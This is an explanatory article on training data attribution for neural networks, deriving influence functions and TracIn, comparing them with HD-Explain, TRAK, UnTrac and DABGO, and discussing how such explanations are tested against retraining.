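# Example-based explanations of neural networks: influence functions, TracIn, and methods that leave the parameters alone

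## What is an example-based explanation, and when is it model-aware?

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to training examples, usually in a short ranked list. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis et al., 2024) distinguishes it from feature-based explanations, which mark the words or image regions that mattered most in the input, and model-based explanations, which replace the model with something simpler, such as a decision tree. Many researchers call the problem training data attribution, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the search for training samples that strongly shaped a given behaviour.

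Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024) give a typical example in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled a new photograph of a frog correctly and with high confidence. Their method, HD-Explain, explained the label by picking three training images of brown frogs much like the one in the photograph. For a photograph of a deer, it picked images of deer on grass. The classifier mislabelled a third photograph, of a bird, and was not very confident. For that label, HD-Explain's picks included an image from outside the predicted class. Two older methods, influence functions and TracIn, picked nearly the same images as each other, and those images fitted the wrong label well. All three methods were explaining the same prediction, so the difference came from the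 methods.

### Basic terms

The *query* is the input whose prediction we want to explain. The classifier is a neural network, a chain of *layers* that each turn one list of numbers into another. A layer's *representation* of an input is the list it produces for that input. Methods that compare inputs by their representations often use the last hidden layer, just before the output. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the layers. ResNet-18, the network in the frog example, has about 11 million.

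Training sets the parameters with the help of a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(z,\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta),$$

where $z=(x,y)$ is an example with input $x$ and label $y$, and $p$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that label. If the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for a frog, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. A query normally comes without a true label, so the methods put the predicted label in its place.

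Training lowers the average loss over the training set in many small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the *gradient*, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A *per-example gradient* is the gradient of the loss on one example. It has one number per parameter, or 11 million numbers for ResNet-18. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes its curvature. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

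*Post-hoc* methods work on a model that is already trained. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) uses a strict definition, under which a method that needs checkpoints from the training run is "intrinsic" because someone had to plan for it, even though it leaves the final model unchanged. By this definition, the usual form of TracIn is not post-hoc, but a reduced form that uses only the final parameters is. A looser definition requires only that the method leave training unchanged, so it includes both forms. The strict definition matters to anyone who downloads a trained model whose developer never released the checkpoints.

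Nearly all these methods give each training example a score for the query and present the highest-scoring examples as the explanation. Many also produce negative scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call the training examples that improve a prediction *proponents* and those that make it worse *opponents*.

### Model dependence and the route through the parameters

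Example-based explainers differ in whether their ranking of examples depends on the particular trained model. When it does, they also differ in whether the score estimates what happens when the model's parameters shift.

Some explainers don't use the model. MMD-critic, for instance, uses only the dataset to select *prototypes*, examples that together represent the data well, and *criticisms*, examples that the prototypes represent badly. Two classifiers trained on the same images would get the same prototypes even if they made quite different mistakes, which is why Sarvmaili and colleagues object that such explanations describe the training set and not the model. The objection applies to most prototype methods but not all. Poché and colleagues point out that one can run the same kind of selection on a network's representations, which makes the result depend on the network.

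In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) used an existing model randomization test to check whether a ranking depends on the model. They ranked the training examples for a query twice, once with a well-trained network and once with a network whose parameters were random, and then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation near one is a failure, because it means that the ranking hardly depends on what the model has learned. Distance between raw pixels failed because it doesn't use the network at all. All five gradient-based scores passed, including influence functions. Among the scores based on representations, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity passed when computed on the last hidden layer, but every measure failed when computed on all the hidden layers joined together, so using a network's representations does not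 guarantee that a ranking depends on its training.

Some explainers that depend on the model consider changes to its parameters, while others keep the parameters fixed. Influence functions estimate how the trained parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the loss on the query. TracIn follows the parameter shifts that training steps cause. HD-Explain keeps the parameters fixed and compares two examples using the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its *input*, such as the pixels of an image.

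| Explainer | Ranking depends on the trained model? | Score passes through a parameter shift? |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic; distance between raw pixels | No | No |
| Distance between last-hidden-layer representations | Yes | No |
| HD-Explain | Yes | No |
| Influence functions; TracIn | Yes | Yes |

Sarvmaili and colleagues call both influence functions and their own method, HD-Explain, "model-aware". The difference they claim is that HD-Explain connects training data to a query "without exploiting the perturbation of model parameters". The word "data-centric" in their paper's title can mislead, because it suggests a method that looks at the data alone. Poché and colleagues use the word in that sense, for comparisons in input space.

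*Datamodels* fit the scheme badly because their scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, not one finished set of parameters. The method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that uses which examples were present to predict the output on the query. The regression coefficients are the scores. Nematov and colleagues found that datamodels did poorly on unusual or ambiguous queries, and they attributed this to models from the same procedure differing most on such inputs.

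### Resemblance and effect

A person who reads the list may want to know which training examples resemble the query by the model's own measure. Hanawa and colleagues describe the resulting explanation as one in which an image is a cat because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". Or the person may want to know which examples, if they had been missing from the training set, would have led to a different prediction. That is a counterfactual, and it has an exact definition. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters after training on everything and $\theta^*_{-z}$ the parameters after training without example $z$. The exact influence of $z$ on the query $z_t$ is

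$$I(z,z_t) = L(z_t,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(z_t,\theta^*).$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ raises the loss on the query, so $z$ supported the prediction. Computing this value for every example takes one full retraining per example, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Influence functions are meant to estimate these values without retraining.

Training examples that resemble the query often affect the prediction, but they don't have to. Suppose a training set contains twenty nearly identical images of brown frogs, all closely resembling the query. Deleting one hardly changes the prediction, because the other nineteen provide the same information, but deleting all twenty may change it a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples generally affect a prediction as a group, with a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

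A close neighbour can even work against a prediction. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) looked at CLIP, a type of model that places images and captions in a common space. For one image and its caption, the nearest training example in that space showed a polar bear. Their method, also called TRAK, uses gradients to estimate how a model's output would change without a given training example. It gave the polar bear example a negative score, which means the example was estimated to work against matching the image with its caption. Nobody retrained the model without the example to test that estimate.

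Park and colleagues did retrain for language models. They used a model with 300 million parameters that had learned a set of facts from short texts, and they trained it again after removing texts chosen in one of three ways. Removing the texts that state the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 12%. Removing the texts most similar to the questions, according to the keyword-search formula BM25, lowered it by 10%, and removing the texts that TRAK selected lowered it by 34%. TRAK's larger effect is surprising, because removing the texts that state a fact should have left the model with no direct evidence for it. Park and colleagues offer several explanations. The labels that mark which text states which fact may contain errors. The model may also combine facts. For example, "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" show only together which country has the largest pyramid.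 Or the model may pick up a pattern of wording, and learn from a sentence about Bulgarians what to call a person from Korea.

The gap also appears at a larger scale. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that contain the relevant fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the model's answer. Many of the latter only reinforced common names or types of relation. The two sets grew more alike with larger models and longer training, so the size of the gap in small models may not hold for large ones. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models on controlled splits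 of the data and found that high-scoring examples are relevant on average but "do not always bear the target properties directly".

### Tests for each kind

*Retrieval tests* measure how often an explainer finds a training example that should rank first. Sarvmaili and colleagues made each query by adding a little noise to a training image or flipping it left to right. The right answer is the original image, and the *hit rate* is the share of queries for which the explainer returns it. Where several answers are acceptable, researchers often report the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average over all queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct example. An explainer that ranks that example fourth scores 1/4 for the query. These tests are easy to run and objective, but they measure resemblance. With slight noise, the original is also the nearest image in raw pixels, so an explainer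 that ignores the model could do very well.

*Deletion tests* check the counterfactual by removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model from scratch and recording how much the prediction changes, preferably compared with the change from removing another set of the same size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists two of several variants: leave-one-out correlation, which compares the scores with the effects of removing single examples, and the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction flips. Removing one image out of 50,000 may affect the prediction less than the random order in which the model trains on the rest, which is a reason to delete groups and average over several training runs.

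The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests the whole ranking and not only its top. Park and colleagues introduced it in this form. For a query $z$, let $\tau_i$ be the explainer's score for training example $i$. The experimenter draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size (half of the data, say), trains a model on each, and records its output on the query, $f(z;\theta^*(S_j))$. The explainer's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

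$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

The final figure is an average over many queries. A value of 1 means the summed scores rank the subsets in the same order as retraining does, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so an explainer can get a perfect score and still be far off about the size of an effect. If it predicts 5, 2 and 3 for three subsets and the retrained models give 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, its LDS is 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlations in general. Adding up the scores of individual examples also ignores interactions between them. With the twenty frogs, the effect of removing one depends on whether the others are still there.

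Randomness in training also distorts the LDS. Two runs on the same subset give different outputs, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantify the effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. The measured value is the noise-free value divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the variance due to training noise to the variance due to the choice of subset, and $R$ is the number of runs averaged per subset. The formula is exact for the ordinary correlation coefficient and approximate for rank correlation. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, so a method with a noise-free score of 0.40 would score about 0.31 with five runs per subset and 0.19 with one. LDS values from papers that used different numbers of runs are therefore not directly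 comparable.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute that retraining takes. Park and colleagues found that a usable estimate requires 100 to 500 models. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that training one minimally useful text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so even 64 retrainings would take more than 500 GPU-days. The paper instead uses retrieval and checks whether the top-ranked images contain the concept. Chang and colleagues could not retrain their 8-billion-parameter model either, but they still tested for a causal effect. They gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. This shows the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

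## How do influence functions and TracIn work through the parameters?

A training example affects a finished network's predictions only through the parameters, which are the network's only record of its training data. Influence functions estimate this effect by starting from the finished model and approximating where the parameters would settle if one example had less weight in training. TracIn estimates it by going back over the training run and adding up the changes in the query's loss at the steps that used the example.

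### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a regression, usually in small datasets. One experiment from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute influence functions for neural networks.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise it. Removing an example $z$ is an abrupt change, so the derivation begins with a gradual one and gives $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

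$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new minimum lies close to the old one. Write $\Delta = \theta_\varepsilon - \theta^*$ for the shift, and approximate each gradient by its value at $\theta^*$ plus its change over the distance $\Delta$. The Hessian $H$ of the training loss gives that change for $R$:

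$$\nabla R(\theta^*) + H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta^*) + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\theta^*)\Delta \approx 0.$$

The term $\nabla R(\theta^*)$ is zero because $\theta^*$ is a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$, so it is negligible. What remains is the parameter shift:

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

By the chain rule, a small shift $\Delta$ changes the loss on the query $z_t$ by about $\nabla L(z_t,\theta^*)^\top \Delta$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

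$$L(z_t,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(z_t,\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The left side is the exact influence, and computing the right side requires only the trained model and the training data. Examples with positive scores are proponents. Koh and Liang's formula describes adding weight to the example, so it has a minus sign and no $1/n$, and helpful examples have negative values.

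An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, which is why outliers often get large scores. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Removing an example hardly moves the parameters in directions where a small shift would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, but a gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where that loss is nearly flat.

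Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a 7, and every image of a 1 seemed to hurt, simply because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many 7s proved harmful.

Koh and Liang also used the scores to trace an error they had deliberately introduced. Their model predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data contained 24 young children, three of whom had been readmitted, and they deleted 20 of the 21 who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four children left in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, since 14 of the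 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a child.

### Broken assumptions and damping

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that training reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions because its loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. When Koh and Liang retrained such a model on handwritten digits, the changes in loss closely matched the scores of the 500 most influential images.

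Neural networks usually break the assumptions behind influence functions. Developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Large networks also have many equally good parameter settings, connected by directions in which the loss doesn't change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the Hessian then lacks full rank, so it has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues.

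The usual fix is *damping*, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some small positive number $\lambda$, adding $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. A level direction then gets a weight of $1/\lambda$ instead of an infinite one, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes all the curvatures positive. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$, for moving away from the finished parameters, so it changes what the calculation estimates.

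Koh and Liang tested damped scores on a convolutional network whose training had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The test was fairly favourable to the method because the network had only 2,616 parameters, and because they measured each actual change by continuing training from the trained parameters instead of starting again from random ones.

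### What the scores estimate in a neural network

Later results were worse, and Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining comes from differences in what the two procedures estimate.

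Retraining from scratch may lead to a distant set of parameters, while the influence-function formula describes shifts close to the finished model. Damping holds the parameters near their old values, unlike ordinary retraining. If the original training stopped early, continuing it without the example also improves the fit to all the other examples, a change unrelated to the removal. Bae and colleagues call these differences the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. Errors in the calculation itself come from treating a curved response as a straight line and computing the inverse Hessian inexactly. In most of the neural networks they tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the gaps.

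They then defined a quantity that the formula does approximate well, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\hat\theta$ be the finished parameters, converged or not, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output. The PBRF for removing $z$ is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\hat\theta)\big) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

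The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training set, measured by the Bregman divergence $D_i$, which is zero when the new output equals the old one. For cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The second term pushes the model to do worse on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Together, the terms describe how the finished model would change if it were pushed away from $z$ with as little disturbance as possible to everything else.

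One linear step towards this solution gives the influence formula with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$. The *Gauss–Newton Hessian* $G$ includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For common losses, it has no negative eigenvalues. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this version of the formula for large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF and is not just a rough approximation to the influence for retraining.

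Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and deleted twenty random training images one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence scores and three measures of the resulting change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
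| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty deletions per network, the individual figures are uncertain, but the contrast between the columns is large. Scores that barely predict the effects of retraining from scratch still track the PBRF, in most cases closely. This shows that the calculation approximates the PBRF accurately, but not that the PBRF is the right target, because Bae and colleagues built it from the same modifications that make the formula usable. They argue that many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, never needed exact retraining effects, though someone who wants to know what the model would have predicted without a given example does need them.

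The straight-line approximation became much less accurate when Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data. Adding up individual scores can therefore poorly predict the effect of deleting a whole group.

Other researchers have tried to justify or replace the formula without assuming a single minimum. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) consider the range of models that random starting points and batches can produce from the same data. They derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings around the finished model and estimating how an example's weight affects the average output over them.

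The formula can also miss examples that support a prediction, even when it predicts retraining perfectly. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, fit a curve that passes exactly through a training point close to the query. Removing the point and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, because the neighbouring points already determine it. The point's influence is therefore zero, although it belongs to the group of points that supports the prediction. The formula gives any perfectly fitted point a score of zero for every query, because the point's gradient is zero. Their alternative starts with uninformative labels on the dataset, gradually changes them to the real ones, and adds up each example's influence along the way.

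### Deriving TracIn

TracIn also adds up effects along a path, but the path is the one that training actually took. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised case in which every training step uses a single example. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters before step $s$ and $z_s$ the example used at that step. The idealised score of $z$ is the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that used $z$:

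$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,z_t)=\sum_{s:\,z_s=z}\big[L(z_t,\theta_s)-L(z_t,\theta_{s+1})\big].$$

Suppose the query's loss starts at 2.3. A step on example A lowers it to 1.9, a step on B raises it to 2.0, and another step on A lowers it to 1.2. A's score is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which makes it a proponent, and B's score is −0.1, which makes it an opponent. The two scores sum to 1.1, the difference between the first loss and the last. Pruthi and colleagues state as a lemma that, over $T$ steps, the scores of all training examples sum to $L(z_t,\theta_0)-L(z_t,\theta_T)$. This holds because each step uses one example, so the intermediate losses cancel in the sum.

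The idealised score is impractical, because the developer would have to know the query in advance and measure its loss at every step. The first simplification uses the fact that each step is small. The drop in the query's loss is then approximately the query's gradient multiplied by the parameter change, with the sign reversed. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta_s$, the parameter change is $-\eta_s\nabla L(z_s,\theta_s)$, so

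$$L(z_t,\theta_s)-L(z_t,\theta_{s+1})\approx \eta_s\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta_s)\cdot\nabla L(z_s,\theta_s).$$

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the query.

Real training uses a *minibatch* of $b$ examples at each step and moves the parameters along their average gradient. There is no obvious way to divide the true change in loss among the members of a batch. The approximate change is easy to divide, because it is a sum with one term per example. Each member gets its own term, and the score becomes

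$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z_t)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{s:\,z\in B_s}\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta_s)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $B_s$ is the batch at step $s$.

This still requires the parameters at every step. TracInCP, the practical form, uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Pruthi and colleagues assume that, between one checkpoint and the next, training visits each example once and keeps the step size constant. For each visit, they use the parameters at the next checkpoint instead of the parameters at the time of the visit. The score then no longer depends on the order in which a run used the examples, which they consider an improvement.

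With a single checkpoint at the end of training, the formula reduces to last-checkpoint TracIn, $\nabla L(z_t,\theta^*)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, which some papers call GradDot. The step size can be omitted because it multiplies every score equally. This form estimates the effect of one more training step on the example, not the example's effect earlier in training. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, note that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* both report results for this form under the name "TracIn". A poor result for "TracIn" may therefore be weak evidence about the method with several checkpoints.

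TracIn adds up the estimated effects of updates that training made anyway, so it "perturbs" the parameters only in a loose sense. It doesn't estimate what would happen if an example were missing. If the training set contains twenty nearly identical images of frogs, each gets a small leave-one-out score, but TracIn gives each a share of the drop in loss that they produced together. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage.

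One can also read the TracInCP score as approximating the effect an example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. On this reading, one can score examples that were never in the training set.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Last-checkpoint TracIn and the influence function use the same two gradients. The only difference that can affect the ranking is the inverse Hessian, and it can turn the ranking upside down. Take a model with two parameters. The query's gradient is $(1,1)$, example A's is $(2,0)$ and example B's is $(0,1)$. The Hessian is

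$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot products are 2 for A and 1 for B, so TracIn ranks A first. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10. Leaving out the common factor $1/n$, the influence scores are $1\times0.1\times2=0.2$ for A and $1\times10\times1=10$ for B. Influence functions therefore rank B first, with a score 50 times that of A.

Training example A moves the first parameter, where the loss is steeply curved, so the other examples soon move it back. Example B moves a different parameter by a smaller amount, but the other examples hardly constrain that parameter, so B's effect builds up.

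Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, give a formula that shows this happening step by step. Start at a minimum, give one example a little extra weight and continue training with step size $\eta$. At each step the example adds a push of the same size, while the rest of the data shrinks the shift so far by a factor of $1-\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the curvature in that direction. After $T$ steps, the example's gradient in that direction has a total weight of

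$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\mu)^t=\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^T}{\mu}.$$

After one step the weight is $\eta$ in every direction, which gives the ranking by dot product. As long as the steps are small enough to be stable, the weight approaches $1/\mu$ after many steps, which gives the influence function. With $\eta=0.1$, the two examples score as follows:

| Training steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
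| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.956 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 10 |

B overtakes A at the third step. The method SOURCE applies this kind of weight between saved checkpoints. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares SOURCE with TracIn on language models. Its version of TracIn weights each checkpoint by the step size times the number of steps the checkpoint covers, which is the weight the formula gives when the curvature is zero.

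Damping by $\lambda$ changes A's score to $2/(10+\lambda)$ and B's to $1/(0.1+\lambda)$. A returns to first place once $\lambda$ exceeds 9.8, because heavy damping makes all directions count almost equally. Influence functions can therefore give different top examples for the same model, depending on the choice of $\lambda$.

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives both scores from a single objective for removing an example. TracIn ignores how the loss on the remaining data changes as the parameters move, while the influence function includes a quadratic approximation of that change, so Khan expects influence functions to be more accurate. The argument is sound for a model near a minimum with a reliable Hessian. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) argues the opposite for short training runs that end far from convergence, where the path of training matters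 more than sensitivity at a final minimum. TracIn follows that path, but it too omits how later steps propagate an earlier change in the parameters.

### TracIn's original experiments

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that an earlier model had rated most likely. They ranked the training images by self-influence, which is an image's influence on the model's loss on that same image. A mislabelled image tends to have high self-influence because the rest of the data gives the model little reason to predict its label. TracInCP found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the ranking. Influence functions and representer points, a method that uses last-layer representations, found less than 50% at the same point.

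All three methods used only the last layer. For influence functions, the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. TracInCP also used several checkpoints, while influence functions used only the final parameters. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so the gradients on those images had probably become small. Earlier checkpoints were saved before the network had memorised them. Part of TracIn's lead may therefore come from using earlier checkpoints rather than from avoiding the Hessian.

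Finding wrong labels by self-influence is also a weak test of how well a method explains predictions. In TracInCP, an example's self-influence is a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths, so it doesn't compare one example with another. A method could find every wrong label this way and still choose poor examples for a query.

A second set of experiments used a network with 240,000 parameters on MNIST, small enough to include all the layers in the calculations. TracIn again found more wrong labels than the other methods. However, the approximation that Pruthi and colleagues used for the inverse Hessian sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores, so influence functions may have done badly for numerical reasons. On the same task with correct labels, they compared the predicted change in loss at individual training steps with the actual change for 100 test images, and found a correlation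 of 0.978. This supports using gradient dot products to approximate the idealised score, but it doesn't test the further approximation of using a few checkpoints instead of all training steps.

Pruthi and colleagues also demonstrated TracIn on larger datasets, again using only the last layer. One model sorted Wikipedia articles into categories and correctly labelled Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, as an office holder. The strongest opponents of this prediction were articles about artists with links to politics, including a pop singer who was also a politician. Pruthi and colleagues had first removed the training articles that the model misclassified. Such articles have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents for many different queries, so they explain little about any one query.

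### Choosing checkpoints and matching the optimiser

TracInCP's ranking depends on which checkpoints the user chooses. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues found that the mislabelled images ranked in the top 10% included more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On MNIST, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched full TracIn better than scores from the last one.

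The TracIn paper recommends choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. At the start of training the loss fluctuates too much, and after convergence the gradients are so small that a checkpoint adds little. The paper also warns that using only the final model could give noisy results. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) takes a similar approach, using three checkpoints at large drops in validation loss and gradients from the final layer only. The weight given to each checkpoint seems to matter less than which checkpoints are chosen, since equal weights gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

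The optimiser can matter more. TracIn's formula assumes that an update points along the example's gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Most large models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which average gradients over recent steps and rescale the update for each parameter separately. Pruthi and colleagues noted that the derivation would change for such optimisers, but they expected TracInCP to keep its form. Later work suggests that TracInCP should change too. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that, among the mismatches in training set-up, applying formulas for plain gradient descent to AdamW training caused the most error. The paper proposes a method that traces an example's effect through AdamW's actual steps.

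A simpler correction, LESS, rescales the training example's gradient as Adam would, then compares gradients by cosine similarity instead of TracIn's dot product. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, classes LESS as a form of TracIn. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), LESS consistently chose better fine-tuning data for Adam-trained models than the uncorrected version.

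### Methods that move the parameters

Influence functions and TracIn use gradients to calculate the effect of a shift in the parameters, without changing the finished model. Some newer methods shift the parameters of a copy of the model and measure the effect.

Isonuma and Titov's UnTrac makes a trained language model "unlearn" a training dataset by *gradient ascent*, taking steps that raise the loss on that data. If the loss on a test set also rises, the dataset had helped the model on that test set. They show that one small step of plain gradient ascent gives approximately the last-checkpoint TracIn score, and one step of Newton's method gives the influence function. UnTrac takes many steps, so it can capture nonlinear changes in the test loss that a single linear step would miss.

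UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each training dataset it scores. A second version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test data once and measures the change in loss on every training dataset. This reversal works for small steps because a step on example A changes the loss on B by about as much as the same kind of step on B changes the loss on A. Both changes depend on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, which is the same in either order.

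Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, apply the reversed approach to individual passages. Their method, DABGO, explains a text that a language model has generated. It makes two copies of the model and takes ten steps of gradient descent on the text with one copy and ten steps of gradient ascent with the other. The first copy becomes more likely to produce the text and the second less likely. An estimate of the curvature for each parameter scales the steps, to limit damage to the rest of what the model has learned. Each training passage $x$ then gets the score

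$$\big|L(x,\theta_-)-L(x,\theta_+)\big|,$$

where $\theta_-$ are the parameters after descent and $\theta_+$ those after ascent. The absolute value removes the sign, so DABGO's ranking does not separate proponents from opponents.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. They took one training step on the ten highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. For Wikipedia, the average change was 78% with DABGO's passages, 57% with BM25's, and 9% with both random passages and those chosen by TrackStar, a gradient-based method. BM25 did better when they used only the top passage, probably because the generated sentences shared so many words with their sources.

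They also retrained the Gutenberg model without the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the generated text more than removing the other methods' passages. This is stronger evidence than the single-step test, but it covers only about four generated texts. DABGO also takes a lot of compute on large training sets, since every query requires two full passes over the data.

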